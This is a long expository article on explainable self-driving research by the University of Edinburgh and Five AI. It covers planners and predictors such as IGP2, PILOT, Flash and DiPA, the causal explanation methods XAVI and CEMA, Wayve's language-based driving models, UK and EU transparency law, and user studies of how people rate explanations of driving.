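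Bosch agreed to buy Five AI in April 2022. AP's *Germany’s Bosch buys British automated driving startup Five* (2022) reports that the company had 140 staff in six British locations and that the price was undisclosed. The company, which now calls itself Five, leads the simulation work in an alliance between Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company.

Its latest project has funding from the British government. Awan (2026) reported the project in August in *Gaussian scene reconstruction and AI to be used to accelerate AV simulation*. The software will turn photographs of real streets into three-dimensional scenes, then use generative AI to vary the weather and lighting. According to the announcement on the site of Zenzic, which coordinates British work on self-driving vehicles, the software will first help to develop cars that still need a driver, and eventually driverless cars.

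### How the company and the university worked together

The best-documented links with Five AI are through people. Albrecht took part in the company's work through a fellowship, recorded in the University of Edinburgh's *Stefano Albrecht awarded Royal Society Industry Fellowship*, and Brewitt and Gyevnar did so through internships. The Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy's *Subramanian Ramamoorthy* lists Ramamoorthy as the company's vice president from 2017 to 2020 and its scientific advisor from 2021 to 2023. Ramamoorthy was therefore an executive at Five AI when the first IGP2 paper appeared. Other company staff also co-wrote the IGP2 and GOFI papers.

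The collaboration also involved money and equipment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022) lists Five AI among the industry sponsors of Albrecht's group. The company therefore had an interest in some of the methods its staff helped evaluate. Outsiders can check part of the work, because the researchers released IGP2's code, which runs on recorded traffic or in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

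Five AI later donated a vehicle platform to the university, which led to the Edinburgh Autonomous Vehicle Initiative, according to EPCC's *Developing a platform for AI for assistive autonomy*. A 2025 job advert, the University of Edinburgh's *Research associate in artificial intelligence for autonomous vehicles*, offered a two-year post under Ramamoorthy. The work would include inferring people's intentions in real time, and three engineers were already helping to build a dataset of driving in dense urban traffic. So Edinburgh planned to continue its driving research, but the advert doesn't mention inverse planning or any of the named systems.

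### No record of the methods in a vehicle

No published source shows IGP2, GOFI, GRIT or OGRIT running in a Five AI car or a Bosch product. The closest evidence is Ramamoorthy's statement, in a profile on the University of Edinburgh website, that "our research ideas have been deployed and demonstrated on public roads in London" in the StreetWise trials, and that Five's development platform also incorporates them. Ramamoorthy doesn't name the ideas there, and works on much more than goal recognition.

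The ideas are less likely to have included IGP2, because the passenger trials took place in late 2019 and the first draft of the IGP2 paper came out in 2020. Companies can test a method before publishing it, but the published version of IGP2 was too slow to run in real time and could not handle traffic lights.

*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, a joint paper by Albrecht, Redford and Ramamoorthy, suggests some influence on Five AI's thinking. It presents interpretable and verifiable prediction as part of the design philosophy "being adopted within Five". The company also lists the IGP2 and OGRIT papers on its research pages. This shows that Five AI approved of the approach, but not that it used any particular algorithm.

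### PILOT: a neural network that starts the planner off

Five AI and Edinburgh authors also wrote three papers that rely more on neural networks. Pulver, Eiras and colleagues (2020), in *PILOT*, address planning. PILOT takes predictions about other road users as given and works out the ego vehicle's own path and speeds. The task is to find a trajectory τ that solves

minimise J(τ), subject to g(τ) ≤ 0 and h(τ) = 0

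The cost J adds up penalties for uncomfortable driving and poor progress. The conditions in g keep the car on the road, within the speed limit and clear of other road users, and those in h make sure a real car could follow the trajectory.

A solver for this kind of problem starts from a first guess and improves it, so a bad guess can lead to a poor answer or none. An earlier planner from the same researchers got its first guess by solving a simplified version of the problem, which took 0.70 seconds on average. PILOT instead trains a neural network to imitate that planner's finished trajectories. The network produces a guess in 0.02 seconds, and the solver then corrects it.

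In CARLA, PILOT took an average of 0.12 seconds per plan, compared with 0.87 for the earlier planner, with almost the same average cost (0.58 against 0.57). These averages cover the 962 of 1,000 test problems that both planners solved. PILOT failed on about 3% of the problems that the earlier planner could solve. Without the solver, the network's trajectories broke the conditions more often, especially those on what a car can physically do.

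PILOT's solver guarantees that a finished plan meets every condition, whatever the network outputs. But the plan avoids other road users only where the system predicts they will be. If a car goes straight on when the system predicted a turn, a plan that meets every condition could still end in a crash.

### Flash: inverse planning with learned speeds

Flash, by Antonello and colleagues, keeps a list of goals, such as staying in the lane or taking an exit, and predicts a trajectory in steps. The map supplies the path to each goal. One of 20 small neural networks predicts how far the car will travel in each of the next five seconds, and the choice of network depends on whether the goal involves a lane change and how many vehicles are nearby. A conventional steering model then combines the path and these distances into a trajectory that a car could drive.

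On about 840,000 samples, the researchers found that the steering model had to correct 241,000 violations of their limit on sudden changes in acceleration. When Flash applied the limits, its accuracy hardly changed.

Flash also defines the likelihood differently. IGP2 bases it on how much worse the driver's path is than the best plan for a goal, whereas Flash bases it on how close the car is to where Flash previously predicted it would be by now if it had that goal. This makes the inference less dependent on drivers being rational, although Flash still lowers the probability of a goal that would require uncomfortably sharp steering.

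After each update, Flash mixes the result with an even spread over all the goals:

new probability = 0.9 × updated probability + 0.1 × (1 / number of goals)

With three goals, a probability that has fallen to 0.01 rises to about 0.04. This corrects two of IGP2's weaknesses, because no listed goal's probability can reach zero and old evidence gradually loses weight.

Flash's main result is on the NGSIM highway recordings, where its error in predicting positions five seconds ahead was 3.62 metres, compared with 3.98 metres for the best earlier method. Each prediction took about 5.5 milliseconds.

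### DiPA: a predictor with no goals

*DiPA* (Knittel, Hawasly and colleagues, 2022) predicts vehicles' movements without using goals. Its neural network takes the recent movements of the vehicles in a scene, compares the vehicles in pairs, and produces several possible futures for each one. Each future has a probability and a spread around the predicted path.

The researchers wanted to avoid two common training problems. If a network's score depends only on its closest prediction, it can add implausible predictions without hurting its score, and a planner might then brake for a very unlikely collision. If the score depends on the probabilities, the network tends to make predictions near the average. For a driver who will merge either ahead of another car or behind it, the average may be a path that nobody would take.

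DiPA's training combines the two approaches. For each recorded example, it gives half of the learning weight to the closest prediction and divides the other half among all the predictions according to how well each fits. On NGSIM, DiPA's most probable prediction had an error of 3.43 metres after five seconds, about 5% lower than Flash's.

DiPA also did well on a dataset that includes junctions and roundabouts. After three seconds, the closest of its six predictions was on average 0.34 metres from the car's real position, while its most probable prediction had an error of 1.28 metres. The two figures use different kinds of average, but the gap suggests that the right future is often among DiPA's predictions but not rated the most probable. A planner that considers every prediction would benefit more from this than one that uses only the most probable one.

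The drawback is that DiPA can't output a driver's likely destination. It also doesn't use a map, so its predictions aren't constrained to follow the road, and Knittel and colleagues acknowledge that it occasionally produces unrealistic ones. They cap the predicted speeds to reduce this problem.

### A partial move towards learned models

The researchers were using both inverse planning and other approaches from early on, although the three papers, taken in order, seem to move steadily away from inverse planning. PILOT leaves prediction to another system, Flash keeps the goals but learns the speeds, and DiPA learns the whole prediction. But PILOT came out in November 2020, the same month as Brewitt's blog post on IGP2, and OGRIT and the explanation systems came out around the time of DiPA or later.

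Five AI and the university divided the work. PILOT, Flash and DiPA each had a first author at Five AI, which needed software fast enough for a real car. Edinburgh students led the work on readable decision trees and explanations. The company's approach to prediction changed with DiPA, which replaced goal recognition with a neural network and was more accurate than Flash on the same recordings. But that comparison was on highways, where knowing a driver's goal helps least, and nobody has published a test of DiPA against IGP2 or OGRIT at a junction.

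For driver assistance, Bosch now favours a compromise between a single large network and separately trained modules. In its *ADAS end-to-end AI*, separate neural networks handle perception, prediction and planning but are trained together. Bosch argues that this keeps the system interpretable and controllable, unlike a single large network. It is less interpretable than GRIT, though, because engineers can see that the system predicts a car will turn without being able to work out why.

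### Wayve and driving learned end to end

Wayve, Britain's best-known self-driving company, took the opposite approach. Alex Kendall co-founded it in 2017 after a doctorate at Cambridge, proposing that a single neural network could learn to drive from raw data. The University of Cambridge calls this a contrarian idea at a time when the industry relied heavily on rules, maps and many sensors. Wayve has since raised far more money than Five AI ever did. A February 2026 headline in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International put its latest funding at US$1.5 billion.

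A network like this has no list of goals or search tree that an engineer could consult after a surprising manoeuvre. Wayve has responded by adding language. Its LINGO-1 model, from 2023, generated commentary on driving and answers to questions about it. LINGO-2, from 2024, both generated commentary and drove the car, and Wayve tested it on public roads.

It is difficult to know whether the commentary is faithful. In 2023, Wayve researchers published LingoQA, a benchmark that scores answers to questions about driving videos, including why a driver should take some action. A model can score well by giving a sensible reason, whether or not that reason influenced any driving. *SimLingo*, which Katrin Renz and Wayve researchers published in 2025, comes closer to testing the connection between language and driving. The researchers give a model different instructions in the same simulated scene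 and check whether its planned path changes to match. This shows that words can affect the driving, but not that an explanation of the driving is faithful.

IGP2 uses its goal probabilities to make decisions, so an explanation built from them is much more likely to be faithful than one from Wayve's system. But Wayve has driven its system on real roads, while IGP2's published driving results all come from simulation.

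### British services in 2026

Self-driving taxis in Britain were still at the trial stage in 2026. In late May, the University of Warwick (2026) reported that Wayve and Uber planned an initial trial of autonomous vehicles on London's roads that year. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, announced in October 2025 that it also intended to carry passengers in London in 2026.

The law was also unfinished. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it expected to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026.

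### What the law requires companies to explain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it is satisfied that the vehicle can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must write its safety principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company has to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act doesn't require a car to explain its driving to a passenger, but the government can demand information from the company, and it is an offence to withhold or falsify certain safety information. Inspectors can also investigate incidents.

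The EU AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, has more explicit transparency requirements. High-risk AI systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and people have a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on such systems, for example about credit or employment. Neither rule applies directly to self-driving cars, because the EU regulates vehicles under separate approval rules. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components.

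In *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer argue that lawmakers and AI researchers mean different things by transparency, a difference they call the transparency gap. The AI Act treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as accountability and protecting people's rights. Research on explainable AI tends to treat it as an end in itself, and to focus on explaining what an algorithm did without considering who needs to know or why. The paper discusses a draft of the Act, but the final version still ties transparency to what people need to do with the information.

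They propose work in four areas: deciding what transparency should cover, settling the legal status of explanation methods, improving how companies show that a system complies, and explaining datasets as well as algorithms. GRIT shows why the datasets matter. After a crash, an inspector could follow every step of GRIT's calculation and confirm that the proved properties held, but would still need to know that its training data came from four locations in Germany, where people drive on the right, and whether anyone had checked that the trees worked on British roads.

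## Turning a plan into a causal explanation

A passenger who asks why a self-driving car changed lanes usually wants to know why it did that instead of, for example, staying behind the car in front. Gyevnar and colleagues based their 2022 explanation method on the view, common in philosophy, that every "why" question implies such a comparison. The answer therefore has to describe what the car could have done instead and how the traffic would have made that alternative worse.

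### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane when another car, vehicle 1, cuts in front of it and slows down. The ego vehicle then moves to the left-hand lane.

An *association* is a pattern in past drives, such as the ego vehicle changing lanes more often when the car in front slows down. This pattern could exist even if slowing cars had no effect on the ego vehicle, because near a junction other cars slow down to turn and the ego vehicle may need a different lane for its own route.

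An *intervention* changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. For example, in a simulator, an engineer could make the car in front slow down, whether or not a junction is nearby, and count how often the ego vehicle changes lanes.

A *counterfactual* question is about one particular drive. For example, given that vehicle 1 slowed down and the ego vehicle moved over, would the ego vehicle still have moved over if vehicle 1 had kept its speed?

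To answer a counterfactual question, people have to keep using what they learned from the real events. *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, gives the example of someone whose cooking sets off a smoke detector, which annoys the neighbours. On an ordinary day, there is a 67% chance that conditions in the kitchen allow cooking to set off the detector. Once the detector has gone off and the neighbours have complained, that chance rises to 91%, and anyone answering a counterfactual question about that day should take the higher figure into account. Similarly, vehicle 1's behaviour suggests that its driver is about to turn right, so anyone who imagines the ego vehicle staying in its lane should assume that the driver still wants to turn.

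Researchers now test driving models directly on such questions. One question in *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a truck parked on the other side of the road. The model has to determine whether the car could have kept going without steering if the truck had drifted half a lane towards it, and predict the car's path over the next 1.5 seconds.

### Reading causes from the search tree

The 2022 method, XAVI (eXplainable Autonomous Vehicle Intelligence), turns the record of IGP2's tree search into a Bayesian network, a set of uncertain quantities joined by arrows that show which ones depend on which. The arrows run from the other vehicles' goals to their trajectories, then to the ego vehicle's macro actions, then to rewards such as driving time and jerk, and finally to the outcome, such as arriving or colliding. The probabilities of the macro actions come from how often the search selected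 each one, including when it did so only to explore. If the search selected "change left" on 18 of 30 visits to a node, that macro action gets a probability of 0.6.

To answer "Why did you change lanes instead of continuing straight?", XAVI needs an effect and a cause. It finds the effect by comparing the average rewards R of the two plans:

ΔR = E[R | actual plan] − E[R | alternative plan]

XAVI mentions the rewards with the largest differences first. To find the cause, it fixes another vehicle's goal g and trajectory s in the network and measures how much this changes the ego vehicle's choices:

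D = Σ p(ω) log₂ ( p(ω) / p(ω | g, s) )

Here p(ω) is the overall probability of a sequence of macro actions ω, and p(ω | g, s) is its probability when the other vehicle behaves as g and s specify. If D is the same for all of a vehicle's possible behaviours, XAVI leaves that vehicle out. Otherwise it ranks the behaviours by increasing D, since a small D means that the behaviour fits the ego vehicle's overall choices.

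This rule favours common behaviour. If vehicle 1 turns right in 26 of 30 simulations, those simulations largely determine the overall choices, so D will be small for the turn even if the turn made little difference. The rule also fails when IGP2 predicts only one trajectory for a vehicle, because D is then always zero. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest removing one vehicle at a time and rerunning the planner as a more reliable test, but warn that this could take a lot of computation.

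Finally, a grammar (a fixed set of rules for building sentences) turns the pieces into English. One sentence generated for the lane-change scene gives the alternative ("If ego had gone straight"), then the effect (the car would have "likely reached the goal slower"), and then the cause ("because vehicle 1 probably changes right then exits right"). Words such as "likely" and "probably" stand for ranges of probability.

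The researchers tested XAVI in two of IGP2's four scenes, running each ten times with varied starting positions and speeds. They compared the sentences it generated with the captions in the IGP2 paper and did not ask any passengers about them. In the lane-change scene, the sentences mostly agreed with the caption. In the junction scene, the ego vehicle had to turn right to reach its goal. XAVI sometimes generated the explanation that turning left would have missed the goal "because vehicle 1 likely turns left", although the actual reason was that the goal was to the right. The researchers acknowledge that vehicle 1 was not directly responsible.

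XAVI also used vehicle 1's lane change and exit to explain two different effects: the ego vehicle would have been delayed in some runs and would have had a collision in others. Vehicle 1's slowing down would better explain the delay, and its sudden cut-in would better explain the collision. XAVI cannot give these separate causes because the smallest cause it can include in an explanation is a whole macro action.

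### How people pick one cause out of many

A forest fire needs a spark, dry wood and oxygen, but people say that lightning caused it. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose that people choose a cause by imagining various ways the situation could have gone, then picking the factor most strongly correlated with the outcome across those possibilities. Oxygen is present in nearly every imagined forest, so it hardly correlates with fire.

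The imagined possibilities tend to be both likely and close to what really happened:

chance of imagining an event = s × (1 if it really happened, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × its ordinary probability

The theory fitted people's answers best with s = 0.73. An event that had a 10% chance and did happen would therefore appear in about 76% of the imagined cases.

To test the theory, Quillien and Lucas used a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. The urns had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of producing a coloured ball. When all three balls were coloured, people rated the 50% urn as the main cause of the win, at 6.5 on a nine-point scale, against 5.5 for the 5% urn and 5.1 for the 95% urn. In many imagined rounds, the 95% urn produces a coloured ball and the 5% urn doesn't, so the result depends on the 50% urn. When the player won without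 a coloured ball from the 95% urn, people rated the 5% urn at 7.7 and the 50% urn at 6.4. They were now imagining rounds in which the 95% urn hadn't produced a coloured ball, so the player needed coloured balls from both of the others.

Other evidence suggests that people think about what would have happened otherwise. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, Gerstenberg et al. found that people judged the two scenes in a pair very differently when the actual events were identical but what would have happened otherwise differed.

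However, *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* mentions scholars who argue that causal and counterfactual judgments can differ. Suppose a slow lorry is just ahead of vehicle 1. The ego vehicle would have changed lanes even if vehicle 1 had kept its speed, but most people would still say that vehicle 1 caused the lane change. Quillien and Lucas's theory can account for many such cases because the possibilities people imagine also include some without the lorry. In another of their experiments, the player needed three coloured balls and drew four, so no single draw was necessary. People still rated the unlikely draws as stronger causes than the likely ones (6.5 against 5.4).

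The theory matches people's average answers better than it matches individual answers. Rehder and colleagues asked 47 students about hormones in mice, using a more complicated set of causes. The theory's correlation with the students' judgments of which hormone was responsible was about 0.95 for the group's average answers, while the individual students' correlations averaged 0.73.

### How CEMA finds causes

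Lucas also co-wrote the paper on CEMA, which implements the theory in software. CEMA needs a question and a probabilistic model that can simulate how the traffic might continue. Gyevnar and colleagues used IGP2 as the model and explained IGP2's own decisions with CEMA.

To answer "Why did you change lanes?", CEMA rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 alternative worlds, or ways the scene could have continued. In each one, CEMA samples the other vehicles' goals and trajectories, then records whether the ego vehicle still changes lanes and what rewards it receives.

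IGP2 sometimes gives a possible behaviour almost no probability, so CEMA first evens out the probabilities:

new probability = (old probability + α) / (1 + dα)

Here d is the number of possibilities, and α was 0.1 in the main tests. If IGP2 gives three trajectories probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, CEMA changes them to about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. Rare alternatives then appear often enough to compare, but the worlds no longer follow IGP2's original probabilities.

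CEMA finds two kinds of cause, both taken from Aristotle. A *teleological* cause is a purpose, such as arriving sooner. To find it, CEMA takes each reward's average in worlds with the lane change, subtracts its average in worlds without it, and ranks the reward with the largest difference first.

A *mechanistic* cause is an aspect of the other vehicles' behaviour. CEMA describes each vehicle by yes-or-no features, such as whether it slows down, stops or is slower than the ego vehicle, and which macro action it performs. It then fits a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight for how well it predicts the lane change. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.

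CEMA rolls back further for mechanistic causes, to the start of the ego vehicle's previous action. Vehicle 1 cut in before the ego vehicle changed lanes, so if CEMA rolled back only to the lane change, the cut-in would happen in every world and CEMA could not determine whether it mattered. CEMA also gives features separate weights for the periods before and after the lane change starts, because the same behaviour can have opposite effects at different times.

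### An example with ten worlds

In this invented example, vehicle 1 is ahead of the ego vehicle and vehicle 2 is some distance behind it. CEMA would simulate separate sets of worlds for purposes and mechanisms, but one set is enough to show both calculations.

| World | Vehicle 1 slows | Vehicle 2 speeds up | Ego vehicle changes lanes | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 s |
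| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 13 s |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 s |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | 13 s |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | 20 s |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | 10 s |
| 7 | No | Yes | No | 10 s |
| 8 | No | No | No | 12 s |
| 9 | No | Yes | No | 11 s |
| 10 | No | No | No | 12 s |

The ego vehicle changes lanes in four of the five worlds where vehicle 1 slows, and in one of the five where vehicle 1 keeps its speed. Vehicle 2 makes no difference, because the ego vehicle changes lanes in half of the worlds whether vehicle 2 speeds up or not. A logistic regression on these ten worlds gives a weight of about 2.8 to vehicle 1's slowing and zero to vehicle 2's speeding up, so the mechanistic explanation is that vehicle 1 slows down.

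The purpose given for changing lanes is to save time, because the average time is 12 seconds with a lane change and 13 without. This one-second difference understates the saving when vehicle 1 slows. In those worlds, changing lanes takes 12.5 seconds on average and staying takes 20. The overall difference is smaller because the ego vehicle usually stays in its lane when the road ahead is clear and staying is quick.

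Gyevnar and colleagues borrow this calculation from randomised trials, which assign treatments at random. In CEMA's worlds, however, the planner chooses whether to change lanes based partly on the traffic. With slightly different times, the calculation could make the lane change appear to waste time. The shorter rollback for purposes reduces this problem because more of the traffic's behaviour is the same in every world, but what the other drivers do next still varies.

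### Tests in IGP2's four scenes

The researchers tested CEMA on five simulated conversations about IGP2's scenes and report that the causes it identified agreed with the original captions. In the lane-change scene, CEMA's first explanation was that changing lanes would shorten the time to the goal. When asked why, it gave the answer "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us", and then explained that vehicle 1 would slow down and turn right. In the merging scene, it correctly identified the driver who stopped to leave a gap. It also found that the stationary car at the front of the queue mattered, since the queue would otherwise have moved on.

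In these tests, the researchers coded each question by hand, including which action it referred to, and ordinary sentence-building software worded the answers. CEMA also considered only what happened within five seconds of the question, so it could not have mentioned an earlier cause.

The answer "slower than us" may partly reverse cause and effect. CEMA compares the two cars' speeds over a period that includes time after the lane change begins. Once the ego vehicle is in a clear lane, it can drive faster, which makes vehicle 1 slower by comparison. Quillien and Lucas treat correlation as a measure of causal strength only when the outcome cannot influence the supposed cause and nothing else influences both.

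When the researchers then added traffic, CEMA still identified the same main causes, both with 20 vehicles (180 features) in the lane-change scene and with 16 vehicles in the junction and merging scenes. The researchers made sure that the ego vehicle's actions stayed the same, so this shows that CEMA can ignore irrelevant vehicles. It is weaker evidence that CEMA could identify the causes of a decision that depended on several cars at once.

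CEMA also gave stable results with fewer simulations. The researchers drew samples of between 5 and 100 worlds, 50 times for each size, and CEMA identified the causes correctly even with small samples. In another test, they increased α from 0 to about 32, which makes all the predicted trajectories nearly equally likely, and the weights hardly changed. The researchers conclude that CEMA is robust to inaccurate predictions, but this test only changed how probable each trajectory was and did not add wrong trajectories or remove correct ones.

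The same result suggests that CEMA departs from the psychological theory. In the urn experiments, people's choice of cause depended heavily on how probable each draw was. CEMA's logistic regression weights mainly reflect how the ego vehicle responds to a behaviour, and depend much less on how common that behaviour is. CEMA also has no equivalent of s. After the rollback, it samples from IGP2's evened-out predictions and gives no extra weight to what actually happened next. With s at zero, the theory would still predict that people choose the 50% urn after the 95% urn had failed, which they did not.

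### The user study

To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, the researchers showed animations of four driving scenes to 54 people and asked them to explain the self-driving car's behaviour. They picked 25 of the best explanations for each scene and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people then rated samples of these from 1 to 5. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew they came from the car.

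On average, CEMA's explanations did about as well as the human ones. The study's statistical model gives these estimates for people with no experience of self-driving cars:

| | CEMA | Human |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations labelled | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No labels | 3.09 | 3.10 |

CEMA's explanations had an advantage over the human-written ones only when people knew which came from the car. The opposite claim in the paper's text apparently comes from a misreading of its own table. When the explanations were not labelled, there was practically no difference, which is a good result for automatically generated sentences. However, the human writers were not driving experts and had to work out the car's reasons from a short animation.

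The researchers also asked participants nine questions about trust in self-driving cars. Half answered before reading the explanations and the rest answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher on the five-point scale among those who answered afterwards. The difference was statistically significant, but the analysis treated each person's nine answers as if they came from nine different people. Correcting this could easily remove the significance.

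Even if the increase is real, it can't be credited to CEMA, because nobody read CEMA's explanations alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly did trust self-driving cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted the cars. Trust remained low overall. Several participants said they would rather see a car drive cautiously, and an explanation of why it was safe to pull out early has to overcome that preference.

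### An explanation is only as good as the simulation

CEMA can learn only from behaviour that its model simulates. On recorded traffic, IGP2 sometimes found no plan to a driver's true goal. Evening out the probabilities would not help there, because CEMA cannot sample a trajectory that IGP2 never produced. CEMA also has nothing to compare if the ego vehicle changes lanes in all 100 worlds, or in none.

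Gyevnár and colleagues answer that CEMA requires relatively little. Many other methods need someone to specify in advance what can cause what, which is hard for changing traffic. CEMA needs only a model that assigns some probability to realistic alternatives, and they expect "any reasonably expressive algorithm" to do so. This is a good argument for using CEMA with different planners, but a model can meet this requirement and still misrepresent how drivers respond to each other. In their later paper on AXIS, Gyevnár and colleagues concede that the requirement is "not always easy to satisfy".

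An alternative is to change one event and keep the rest of the scene fixed. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, simulate the real scene and a copy in which one vehicle never takes a particular action. They plan for a second vehicle in both, and if its plans differ enough, they count the action as a cause. This avoids confusing a cause with something that merely accompanies it. They tested the method on 115 scenes from recorded German motorway traffic, where it did notably better than their own earlier reward-based method. The method also depends on a model, because they must specify how vehicles move and estimate what each driver cares about from a single decision.

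### Faithful to the planner or consistent with its behaviour

An explanation can be faithful even if it relies on a mistaken prediction. Suppose that IGP2 expects vehicle 1 to turn right, but the driver of vehicle 1 is looking for a parking space. "I changed lanes because vehicle 1 was going to turn right" is wrong about the driver but may be right about why the ego vehicle moved. CEMA can identify that reason because it simulates with the same model that IGP2 uses to plan. If CEMA used a different model, its explanation could describe decisions that IGP2 would never make.

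The University of Edinburgh (2024) says the project aims to produce explanations "extracted from the vehicle's planning process". XAVI fits that description well because it works from the record of the search that chose the action. However, the XAVI paper doesn't claim that the method is completely faithful, because it has no proof of this and XAVI does not represent how the search updates its scores.

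CEMA's explanations are further removed from the planner's original calculation, because CEMA runs new simulations with altered probabilities and looks for patterns in what the ego vehicle does. Two planners that worked in completely different ways would get the same explanation if they behaved the same in every simulation. The explanations are therefore consistent with the planner's behaviour, which is stronger than sounding plausible, but nobody has shown that they are faithful to the original decision.

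A more direct check would resemble the fallen-tree test for language-based driving models. Researchers would rerun the planner on the recorded scene, changing only vehicle 1's behaviour so that it kept its speed. If the ego vehicle still changed lanes, vehicle 1's slowing was not necessary for the decision, although it could still have contributed. CEMA's tests did not include this check. AXIS comes closer because it lets a language model request specific changes to a simulation, such as removing a vehicle.

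## What people accept as a good explanation of driving

CEMA can answer the same question with a purpose or with a mechanism. To find out which kind of answer people prefer, Gyevnar and colleagues collected explanations of driving from one group of people and asked a second, larger group to rate them. The raters gave the highest scores to explanations that seemed to mention the car's goals. The study could not test whether those explanations were accurate.

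### Treating a car as if it had goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. If someone walks to the fridge, an observer can assume that they want a beer and believe there is one inside, without knowing anything about their brain. This kind of explanation still works when circumstances change. For example, someone who wants to drive home will still try to get there if the usual road is closed. Inverse planning applies this stance to other drivers.

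Most software that explains AI systems describes mechanisms. Gyevnar and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. The examples below are for a scene in which a car turns right and stops at a crossing.

| Kind | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | The purpose of the action | It stopped to keep the pedestrians safe |
| Mechanistic | What led to the action | It stopped because two pedestrians were waiting |
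| Counterfactual | How things could have gone differently | With no pedestrians, it would have driven on |
| Descriptive | What happened | It turned right, stopped and then drove on |

Gyevnar and colleagues cite some earlier research in which people preferred counterfactual explanations. In an experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, a program judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants were more satisfied when it told them how much less a person would have had to drink to be under the limit than when it told them which drinks had caused the result. Gyevnar and colleagues expected a different result for self-driving cars, because people might treat such a complex system as an agent with reasons.

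They also distinguish two forms of counterfactual. "If the pedestrians had not been there, the car would not have stopped" identifies a cause, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" implies a reason for stopping. In the study, they asked only for the first form. XAVI's sentences take the second form, describing what would have happened if the car had gone straight on.

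### Who wrote the explanations and who rated them

The researchers recruited 54 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, in which one car was blue. The animations included close versions of IGP2's four scenes and others, such as one where a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck. The researchers told participants where the blue car was going and gave them four prompts per scene, one for each kind of explanation. Half of the participants read that the blue car was self-driving, while the others read only that it was a car. The participants gave 1,347 usable answers.

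Another 382 people rated the 986 answers to the three prompts that asked for more than a description. After a short lesson on the terms, each person watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it, and each explanation received five to seven ratings. The raters scored how much each explanation focused on the car's goals, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also scored whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These last three scores had correlations above 0.8, so the researchers averaged them into a single measure of quality.

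In a separate question, raters said how strongly they agreed that the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car and when not to. The researchers call this measure "Trust", but someone could agree strongly because the explanation had convinced them *not* to trust the car.

The study's public dataset, HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), contains the 14 scenes, more than 1,300 explanations and the ratings. It also records how much the raters wanted an explanation of each scene and why, but the researchers did not analyse this data. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues had already used the name HEADD for the explanations they released with CEMA.

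Other researchers can use HEADD to check whether a program's explanations resemble the ones people give and like, but not whether the program's explanations are faithful, because the writers saw only the blue car's movements and the dataset has no record of a planner's decisions.

### How far purpose predicted the ratings

On a five-point quality scale, explanations written for the teleological prompt scored 0.09 higher than those written for the counterfactual prompt (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), and those written for the mechanistic prompt scored 0.10 higher (0.05 to 0.14). Both differences are small. On the trust question, explanations for both prompts scored only 0.04 higher than those for the counterfactual prompt, and the interval for the teleological prompt included zero. Explanations for the teleological prompt, which asked for a purpose, were therefore rated no better than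 those for the mechanistic prompt, which asked for a mechanism.

The more a rater thought an explanation targeted the car's goals, the higher they tended to score its quality and its help in judging when to trust the car. To compare goals with other features, the researchers removed one feature at a time from their statistical model and measured the fit with the Akaike information criterion, where a higher number means a worse fit. For quality, the criterion was 14,262 without the goal scores, 14,139 without the scores for road layout and 14,108 without those for other road users' actions. Removing the goal scores also worsened the fit most when predicting answers to the trust question. The pattern held even among explanations written for the mechanistic and counterfactual prompts.

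This is weaker evidence than the comparison of prompts, because the same person scored both purpose and quality. Someone who liked an explanation may have been more likely to see a purpose in it. Unlike the writers, the raters did not know the blue car's destination, so an explanation that mentioned it gave them new information. A passenger usually knows the destination and might value such an explanation less.

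The comparison was also somewhat unfair to counterfactuals. For the counterfactual explanations, writers had to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, but raters judged how well the answers explained what the car had actually done. For the teleological explanations, writers had to explain why the car took its actions "over different actions", which already invites a comparison with alternatives. The result is a good reason not to answer "why" with only a list of changed circumstances, but it is weak evidence against explanations that compare the car's action with an alternative, as XAVI's do.

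By the raters' scores, 719 of the 986 explanations people gave (73%) contained at least two of these kinds. CEMA's mix of purposes and mechanisms is therefore close to how people explain driving.

Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, especially those written for the teleological and mechanistic prompts. Explanations written for those two prompts still rated higher when the researchers controlled for length. But the raters read at their own pace, and a long explanation may be less welcome when a car speaks it aloud during a manoeuvre.

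### Seeing purpose in anything that moves

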